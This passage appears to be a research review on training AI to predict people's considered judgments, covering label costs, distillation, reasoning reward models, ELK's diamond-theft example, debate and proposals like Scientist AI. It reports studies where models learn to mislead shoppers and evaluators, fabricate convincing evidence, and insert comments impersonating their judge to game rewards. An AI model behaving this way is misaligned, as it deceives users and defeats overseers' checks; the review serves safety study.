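They also tried training the model on weak labels first, then buying good labels only for the questions where it was least certain. This seemed to help slightly when the budget was just large enough to buy some good labels. For slow judgments, this would mean collecting the fast answers first, training a model on them, and asking people to deliberate only on the questions where the model is still uncertain.

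Later work often compares human labels with labels from a language model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise posts. They used pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30. A pair written and labelled by models cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. To score a trained model, they had another model compare its responses with reference responses.

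Most of the benefit from machine-made data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which scores levelled off or fell. On helpfulness, one model's answers beat the reference 88% of the time at a smaller budget but only 79% at $1,000. Spending $1,000 on human labels bought 769 pairs, which helped little. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, human data overtook the best machine-made data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries.

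Banerjee and colleagues also found that dividing $13,000 between the two sources did no better on average than the better source alone. This seems to contradict Mallen and Belrose, possibly because Mallen and Belrose trained on the good labels last, whereas Banerjee and colleagues combined both kinds in one dataset. The human labels also differed. Those in Banerjee and colleagues' study were quick judgments by crowdworkers at $1.30 each, so the study mostly compares machine judgments with fast human ones. If a slow judgment costs $100, as the outside presenter of the 2018 report estimated, $13,000 buys only 130.

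Human involvement did not guarantee good labels either. One of the human datasets consisted of preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. A comment's score depends on how funny it is and how many people saw it, as well as how helpful it is.

Some methods get more out of a few good labels by extending them to other examples. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 human preference labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The probe then labelled further examples for training. The results matched those from between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. *EnGRICH* (2026) mixes labels that differ in detail. All of its 60,000 training pairs record which response was better, but only 12,000 include supervision based on a person's written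 critique.

Another approach is to send each question to the cheapest source that can be trusted to answer it. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast model when that model's estimated uncertainty is low, a slower reasoning model when it is higher, and a person when it is very high. It sets the two cut-offs so that, with 95% probability, no more than 5% of the labels are wrong. On 500 mathematics problems, it cost 78.5% less than using people for every question, and about 4% of the labels were wrong.

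The "human" labels, though, were the benchmark's own answers, and no people took part. Zeng and colleagues assumed that each label cost as much as 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words) of model output. Five hours of expert work would cost far more, so the saving would depend almost entirely on how many questions still went to a person.

The guarantee also takes a lot of time. Even if the machine made no mistakes during testing, it would take 59 checked answers to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, because a machine that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 59 in a row right. At five hours each, those answers would take 295 hours, nearly three times the whole budget.

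Machine labels are not always cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) put the cost of labelling one example at no more than a quarter of a cent with a model run on one's own hardware, about 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro, and 41 pence with three crowdworkers. The strongest models save little money on quick judgments like these, but they can save much more on judgments that would take a person hours.

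### When the machine does the thinking

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, which usually improves its answers to hard questions. Developers can have the model answer many questions this way and train a faster model to predict its conclusions. The original plan described the same kind of distillation, but with humans doing the slow reasoning.

In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3.8-27B, a model that can answer immediately or think first. For each question, they let the model reason and recorded the probability it finally gave each possible answer. They then trained the model to give those probabilities without reasoning first. The training needed neither correct answers nor a stronger teacher. The table shows results on about 11,000 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The last column is the average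 gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, before training | 73.8% | 17.0 points |
| Answer after long reasoning | 79.5% | 10.1 points |
| Immediate answer, after training | 79.2% | 1.5 points |

The trained model kept nearly all the benefit of thinking and took about a tenth of a second per question. It was also much better calibrated than its teacher, possibly because a model tends to be nearly certain of an answer once it has reasoned its way there. The trained model has to predict the answer without the reasoning, so on questions where the teacher could have reached different answers, it would learn to spread probability across them.

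A model that is well calibrated on a benchmark may be poorly calibrated elsewhere. Duan and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that makes single-step decisions, in controlled experiments on probability. Jev often identified the most likely outcome but gave it far too high a probability. When Jev chose each step in long customer-service tasks, the typical task finished faster but fewer tasks succeeded, because small errors accumulated, as they can in amplification.

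Silvestri and Cetin (2026) ran an experiment even closer to the 2018 task in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*. They cut a model's reasoning off at a random point and trained a copy of the model to predict the answer that the full reasoning had led to, which is like predicting Alice's final answer from her first minute of thought. On school mathematics problems, this training raised accuracy from 26% to 64% when reasoning was limited to about 100 words, and lowered it by only about one point without that limit.

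On a harder set of math problems, the same training raised accuracy with short reasoning only from 9% to 12%, and accuracy with full-length reasoning fell from 34% to 24%. Some conclusions apparently can't be predicted from the early steps.

Developers can also train the fast model on the reasoning itself. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) combined this with training on final answers alone. The student learned the whole chain of thought for questions on which a reasoning model and a quicker one disagreed, which suggested the question was hard, and only the final answer for the rest. Researchers could use a similar rule to ration human deliberation, by asking for slow judgments only on questions where a fast model and a slow one disagree.

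### Reward models that reason

A conventional reward model reads a response and produces a score at once, so it imitates a fast judgment. *RM-R1* (2025) introduced reward models that reason before they judge. For a general question, the model writes its own criteria and then compares the responses against them. For a mathematics or programming problem, it works out its own solution before judging the responses. Training starts with examples of good reasoning and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards verdicts that match the known labels. On average across three benchmarks, the resulting models beat much larger ones, including GPT-4o, by up to 4.9%.

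The labels behind such training are often quick human preferences. *Think-RM* (2025) starts from pairs of responses with recorded preferences. A reasoning model judges each pair several times, and the researchers train the reward model on the longest chain of thought that ends in the recorded preference.

This method makes a fast label look like a slow judgment, but the conclusion is still the fast one. If a hurried person preferred a confident wrong answer, the method discards reasoning that exposes the mistake and keeps the longest argument for that answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses no example reasoning and rewards the model only for its verdicts, but the model can still learn any mistakes in its labels. Teaching a model what people conclude after deliberation requires at least some recorded verdicts from people who deliberated.

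More thinking also has diminishing returns. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether a computer-using agent completed its task. Longer reasoning improved the weakest judge by a few points and the best judges hardly at all. Running the same judge twice on the same input changed 6–9% of its verdicts. The strongest judges often deal with such noise by writing many long critiques. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), this makes them a large part of the cost of reinforcement learning. Developers therefore have a practical reason to distil a slow judge into a fast one.

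### Whose judgment the label records

A label made this way records the answer a machine produces after reasoning. That answer may be more accurate than a person's conclusion, but the original goal was to predict the person's conclusion, so researchers have to test separately how well the two agree.

Consistency is no substitute for that test. The judge that labelled Banerjee and colleagues' training data voted 32 times on each pair, and on average 92% of its votes on helpfulness agreed with its own majority. A judge that always preferred the longer response would score 100%. For the separate model that scored their results, Banerjee and colleagues did compare its verdicts with those of two people, both authors of the paper:

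| Agreement on 50 comparisons per task | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 80% | 60% |
| Between the judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| Between the judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with each other, though with only 50 comparisons the margin of error is more than ten percentage points. And when two people choose the same summary only 60% of the time, a model can match that rate without having learned much about what either of them values.

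Some developers do not compare their model judges with human judgments. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that reasons about responses in Indian languages but was compared only with labels made by other models. The paper acknowledges that the judge had not been validated against the preferences of people who use those languages. Such a comparison will not reveal errors that the models share.

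Testing a model's predictions of slow judgments requires slow human labels, and those labels can't safely be used for training too. A model usually looks more accurate on examples it has trained on, so an error rate measured on them would be too low. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) studies how to divide a small set of human labels between training and testing, using each label only once. With 20 slow labels, setting aside half for testing leaves ten for training and still gives only a rough estimate of the error.

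The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in industry. Companies mostly use machine-made data where models are more reliable than people, but they still need people to establish what is true at the limits of the models' abilities. Academic studies find that machine-made preferences work about as well as human ones, but leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

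### Judging after the consequences

A shopper who wants an 8K television and is told that a certain model is 8K may deliberate for hours and still buy the wrong one. The shopper's judgment of the advice will improve most when the television arrives.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings made in hindsight. In ordinary training from human feedback, evaluators rate a conversation as soon as it ends, so they have to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess by exaggerating. In their method, a simulated customer makes a decision, a language model simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing that result. The simulation can leave out the assistant's claims, so exaggerating doesn't improve the outcome the evaluator sees.

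Liang and colleagues used a language model as both customer and evaluator during training, but tested the finished assistants on 200 people. Each participant needed a product that met a requirement and had to ask the assistant about the products' features, which were hidden. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. The measure of actual benefit was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

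| Result for participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two assistants were nearly the same, with the one that misled people rated slightly higher. The study collected a quick judgment and a better-informed one from the same person, which is what the slow-judgment project needed, and the two judgments differed a great deal.

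A rating given in hindsight differs somewhat from a considered judgment, because a person who knows the result may blame an adviser for good advice that turned out badly through bad luck. Training on such ratings is also closer to what Ought called outcome supervision than to judging an action in foresight. The method also needs a simulator that gets the consequences roughly right. For televisions, the simulator had a list of features and prices. No such list exists for a policy whose effects appear over 30 years, and a simulator that is wrong about the policy will lead to confident ratings of results that would not happen.

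### What a new dataset would need

Each data point should still pair one person's fast and slow judgments of the same question. The fast judgment is the baseline that a model has to beat. Several people should also judge each question, so that researchers can test whether a model predicts one person's conclusion better than it predicts everyone else's.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) shows that people will make many judgments each under the right conditions. Its 21 evaluators each judged 100 conversations for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness, far more than most ThinkAgain players managed. The software timed their work, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. A judgment took a little under a minute on average, and explaining it aloud afterwards took about five minutes more. These were still not slow judgments, because the evaluators had already decided before they began explaining. A new dataset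 could ask for the explanation first and let the person revise the answer.

Researchers need to record how long each person works, because a limit of several hours gives little indication of it. But time alone is a poor measure of care. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), people labelling tweets sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to less than 9, and their pace on a tweet had almost no relation to whether they agreed about it. Recording which sources each person opened and what they took from them would better show whether the extra hours changed the person's evidence or only their confidence.

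Some people should also repeat a slow judgment after enough time to forget the details. Their answers would show the lowest error any predictor could achieve, which the 2018 results lack. If a person's two answers differ by d, the minimum mean squared error is half the average of d². Answers that typically differ by 20 points would imply a minimum of 0.02. The best 2018 algorithm had an error of 0.098 on Fermi questions. Much of that error would have been avoidable if the minimum were 0.02, but almost none if it were 0.09.

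The questions and their answers must be absent from the models' training data. The safest way is to write questions about events that happen after the training data ends, and to keep people's judgments private until the test is over. Any search tools the models use must not return the questions or answers either.

A first version could be useful without being very large. If 20 people each spent an hour on each of 20 questions, with five people assigned to each of 80 questions, the slow judgments would take 400 hours. Fast judgments of the same questions would add just over three hours, and repeating two slow judgments per person would add 40. This would produce 400 pairs of fast and slow judgments, more than the number of ratings used to train the conceptual-reasoning judge. Twenty questions per person would be too few to measure skill from accuracy alone, but the written reasons would provide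 much more information about each person than ThinkAgain's probabilities did.

New research papers would make good questions. A researcher could rate a paper's usefulness after 30 seconds with the abstract, then again after reading the paper for an hour. A model trained before the paper appeared could not have seen it, and published assessments would not settle how useful it is to that particular reader. ThinkAgain tried this task but could not find enough volunteers, so a new attempt would probably have to pay participants.

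## Whether predicted human judgment is a safe thing to optimize

Even a model that predicts slow judgments perfectly might be dangerous to rely on, and Christiano gave the strongest reason. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), he imagines training an AI to make money for someone and to answer that person's questions about the world. The developers train it on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope it will also report everything else it has worked out. If it bought a stock because it expected a merger, it should mention the merger when asked.

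Training an AI on human judgments could produce one that reports its own information or one that predicts what a person would answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. Both give the same answers as long as people are right. On questions that people can't answer correctly, a human simulator will repeat their mistakes even if it has the information to correct them.

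Christiano saw two reasons why training might favour the human simulator. First, if the training answers contain predictable mistakes, a human simulator reproduces them and scores better than an honest AI. Second, an AI that already has to predict people to make money can reuse that ability, whereas answering honestly requires a new translation from its internal workings into language. In his illustrative figures, the translation takes 10,000 bits to specify, while predicting the human answer takes 1,000. He designed a training method to cancel this advantage. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up based on work with him, identified many problems with the method and fixes for only some of them.

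In slow-judgment prediction, a human simulator would not be an accident of training, because the scoring rule asks for one.

### A theft that deliberation cannot find

In Christiano, Cotra and Xu's main example, an AI guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted recordings, and the AI picks a sequence they would rate highly. Some sequences end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the real room.

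Suppose the AI considers 1,000 plans, and people judge each recording for longer and longer. The numbers here are invented.

| What happens to the diamond | Plans | Wrong after 30 seconds | Wrong after five hours | Wrong after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in the vault | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone steals it and leaves visible signs | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone steals it and leaves no visible sign | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

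Five hours of thought removes two-thirds of the errors, but thinking for the rest of the week removes no more, because the recordings don't contain the information needed to find the others. People who knew how common undetectable thefts were would give each of the 920 clean recordings a 98% chance of showing the real diamond. That estimate would be well calibrated and more thought would not change it, so it is a fully considered judgment.

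But the prediction model has to represent the theft in some form to predict what the camera will show afterwards. A direct translator would therefore give the 900 safe plans 100% and the 20 undetectable thefts 0%. Under the 2018 scoring rule, a human simulator would have an error of zero and the direct translator an error of about 0.02, nearly all of it from the 20 thefts that people missed.

Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021) gives a formula that shows why better reasoning doesn't help. An ideal person who has made observations ω answers a question q with

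Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here s is a possible state of the world, and O(s) is what the person would observe in that state. The person works out how likely each state is, given what they saw, and answers accordingly. If the real diamond and the fake produce the same observation ω, the formula gives the same answer for both. A direct translator can distinguish worlds that look identical, so the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding an AI for answers that vary more. But an AI could also earn that reward by adding variation that has nothing to do with the diamond.

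### Amplified judgment and questions of value

One reply is that the goal was always amplified judgment, so an unaided person watching a recording is the wrong comparison. This reply works when people lack only time, attention or expertise. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a camera with 100 software flaws that a person could think of. A human operator builds a plan around flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. Helpers who checked all 100 would find the tampering.

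The reply is weaker if the attack exploits a property of transistors that no person or helper has discovered. Christiano and colleagues see a difficulty even if the helpers are honest and competent, because training may be a much more efficient way for neural networks to acquire information than science is for people and their helpers. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. A developer might then have enough compute to train only the first.

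This argument concerns the worst case. The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that would work whatever a model had learned, so it would reject a proposal over a single plausible counterexample. The argument does not show that amplification fails on most questions, and Christiano still thought something like amplification would be necessary. His impression in 2021 was that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected sufficiently capable models to learn honest reporting, while many alignment researchers doubted that the whole effort could succeed.

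Later experiments show that a model can have the right information and still not report it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) returned to the shopping assistants from the earlier study of ratings made in hindsight. They either told each assistant whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted or left this unspecified. When one assistant had been told the product did not have the feature, it claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before training on customer satisfaction and 67.9% after. When it had no information, it claimed the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after.

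The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice question. Its claims no longer tracked those estimates, so they concluded that the model had mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it. The multiple-choice question is an imperfect measure of belief, and these assistants learned to please people rather than to predict them. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that a model will be honest simply because it has the facts.

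Evans defended the project on the grounds that it was ultimately about preferences. If Alice knows everything relevant about iron tablets and decides that the benefit isn't worth the side effects, there may be no further fact that could make her wrong. In that case, a human simulator would be what she needs. But approval of a plan usually depends on facts as well. If Alice approves of a plan for the vault because she falsely believes it keeps the diamond safe, her approval is mistaken even though nothing is wrong with her values.

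So the defence holds once the facts are known. This suggests using one system to report what a plan would do and another to predict what people would think of the plan given that report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu similarly argue that honest answers to plain factual questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, may be enough to use a very powerful AI safely.

### When another system searches for approval

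People's 98% confidence in the clean recordings is right only if nothing selects plans for how good they look. Suppose a planner selects the plans with the tidiest recordings, and a frozen picture looks tidier than guards chasing a thief. If half of the selected plans are undetectable thefts, people who are 98% confident will be right half the time. A predictor of their judgment could still have zero error on every plan, including the thefts.

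The predictor's own mistakes add another risk. If it wrongly gives a perfect rating to one plan in 10,000, a test on 100 random plans will probably miss the problem, but a planner that searches 100,000 plans will find about ten such plans on average.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model for approval affects real people's judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model trains to score well with a reward model. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer and 10 minutes to judge a program, and earned more for being right.

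| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, evaluations made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

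Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the second version of the reading task, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not making less effort. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that evaluators wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

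These results support Evans's claim that signals that are quick to collect diverge from slow judgment when a model is optimized for them. The correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people with no time limit, so accuracy on those questions measures agreement with slower judgments. Training hardly changed that agreement, but it raised approval from evaluators who had three minutes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

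The study also gives reason to doubt that slow labels are enough. In the second version, the reward model had learned from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, but training against it still produced more convincing wrong answers. The people who established the correct answers had not read the trained model's arguments, and nobody tested whether five hours would have protected the evaluators from those arguments or given them more time to be persuaded.

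The other study by Liang and colleagues used simulated conversations about restaurants and university courses, and it also found that satisfaction rose during training while the actual benefit to the customer fell. In both studies, the models that learned to mislead were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used more capable models and a machine judge. They trained a model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its solutions. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

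In a second arrangement, the model also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. This resembles amplification, because the critic uses the stronger model's abilities to help the weaker judge. The judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones held steady for much longer, and accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

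The more lasting benefit matters most for considered judgments. On mathematics problems, a developer can check the answers and stop training when accuracy begins to fall. The developer has no such check on questions of policy or ethics, so the rising reward would look like progress even if the answers were getting worse.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words, which also prevented it from explaining subtle errors. They had instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these learned to nitpick like the others, because only a rejection earned reward. When the team instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, the critic learned slowly. When they had the judge choose between two solutions, as many reward models do, the model learned to exploit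 the judge even faster.

Other results from 2026 suggest that this kind of help has limits. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge?*, 2026) found that debate helped more than one-sided advice only when the judge was capable enough. According to Kenton and colleagues, a separate team led by Wells found that debate training made solutions more accurate, but that critics learned to win with spurious objections. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* explains that this can happen because training rewards debaters for persuading the judge, while the judge does not learn.

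Researchers also disagree about whether the critic has to train alongside the model it criticises. Kenton and colleagues thought it essential, because critics that did not train gave no benefit. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* found no clear difference between improving both sides and improving only the one that proposes answers. But its debaters improved only by producing many outputs and keeping the ones the judge preferred, which is a weaker form of optimization than training. It also found that models could overfit a judge this way, and that extra rounds of debate reduced the overfitting.

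### Deliberation that ends in different places

Everything so far assumes there is one slow judgment to predict. Christiano's fixed-point construction guaranteed at least one stable set of answers, but there could be several. Suppose Alice ends up 70% in favour of a policy if she reads the case for it first, but 40% if she reads the case against it first, and further thought would not change either position. If both orders are equally likely, a model scored on squared error does best by predicting 55%, a conclusion she never reaches. An AI that chose what she read first could also determine which conclusion she reached.

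*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tested whether reflection changes people's judgments about four well-known kinds of philosophical case. In one kind, a person has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, and participants judge whether the person has knowledge. The researchers made some participants wait before answering, offered others money, asked others to justify their answers, and prompted others to think analytically. None of this changed the answers, and people who generally prefer careful thinking answered much like everyone else.

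This is partly good news for anyone predicting slow judgments, because a quick answer to questions like these is nearly as good as a slower one. But Kneer and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which more reflective people were just as sensitive as others to the order of the cases or the font. If so, irrelevant details can still sway the judgment of someone who reflects carefully.

The experiments tested only brief reflection by people working alone. Some philosophers argue that the judgments that matter come from dialogue, in which someone raises objections and varies the example, and Kneer and colleagues did not test this. The experts who discussed their ratings of arguments at length did change their minds. But they were one group, and a second group with the same texts might have agreed on something else. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to separate groups,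 giving each group the arguments in a different order, and comparing their conclusions. If the groups reached very different conclusions, a model should predict the range of conclusions and which procedure leads to each.

In an interview with Filan on AXRP, Christiano worried about the same problem on the scale of a whole society. People are gradually working out what they want and how to live together, and AI will change how they talk and think about it. If this goes wrong, no one outside the process can notice and start again, and a society that took a bad path will be content with the result. He said he would be scared to learn that a world with AI and a world without it would reach different views of what is good, though he would not know which was right.

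This weakens the defence based on preferences. Even if no fact determines which considered judgment is correct, people can care which one they reach, and they may object to a machine choosing for them. A predictor trained on records of deliberation that AI has already influenced would pass that influence on.

### Predictors designed to be safe

Researchers have proposed several ways to use powerful predictors without optimizing for human approval. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a training method that would favour the direct translator. They considered penalising long computations, because a human simulator has to work through a person's whole reasoning, while a translator might just look up the answer. But if the AI's model of the world is enormous, translation might take longer than imitating a person. They thought the penalty might still work with carefully chosen training questions,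 but did not settle whether it would.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) try to avoid having to solve that problem. They treat a language model as a predictor of what various "cameras" would record, including the text that people post online. A user could specify that a researcher starts a project today and ask what a camera on the researcher's desk would show a year later. The intended result is a human simulator, which is close to what Evans and Stuhlmüller wanted, a machine that predicts the outcome of a long deliberation without waiting for it to happen.

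The danger is that the model predicts something other than a human. If a user asks for an outstanding research paper from 2040, the model may reasonably predict that an AI would have written it, and then imitate that AI, including any harmful aims it might have. Hubinger and colleagues call such problems potentially fatal but think carefully chosen conditions could avoid many of them. They regard the approach as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from models of this kind. The approach would not reveal the undetectable theft, because users can only specify and request observations. They accept that planning directly with such a predictor would probably still require access to information it has but does not output.

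Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, object to approval as a training signal altogether. They argue that models that imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that training on human feedback makes this worse by rewarding outputs for their effect on evaluators. Their proposal, Scientist AI, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. Its training never uses the consequences of its predictions, so it gets no reward when a prediction influences people. Ordinary, inspectable code handles any task that requires action, and the predictor determines what that code may do.

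Such a system could assign separate probabilities to "the diamond is in the vault" and "Alice would conclude after a week that the diamond is in the vault". If it gave the first 2% and the second 98%, the difference would be a warning that Alice was missing something. Slow judgments would then be one of the useful things to predict, but not the standard for deciding what to do.

But Bengio and colleagues' safety arguments depend on the predictor coming close to the ideal probabilities. Much of its training data is text that people wrote, so it might still learn to predict what people would say about the vault instead of what is true of it. A predictor with no stake in the outcome can also still make mistakes. If an agent can keep submitting plans until the predictor allows one, it may find a plan that the predictor has misjudged, much as Wen's model found arguments that its evaluators misjudged.
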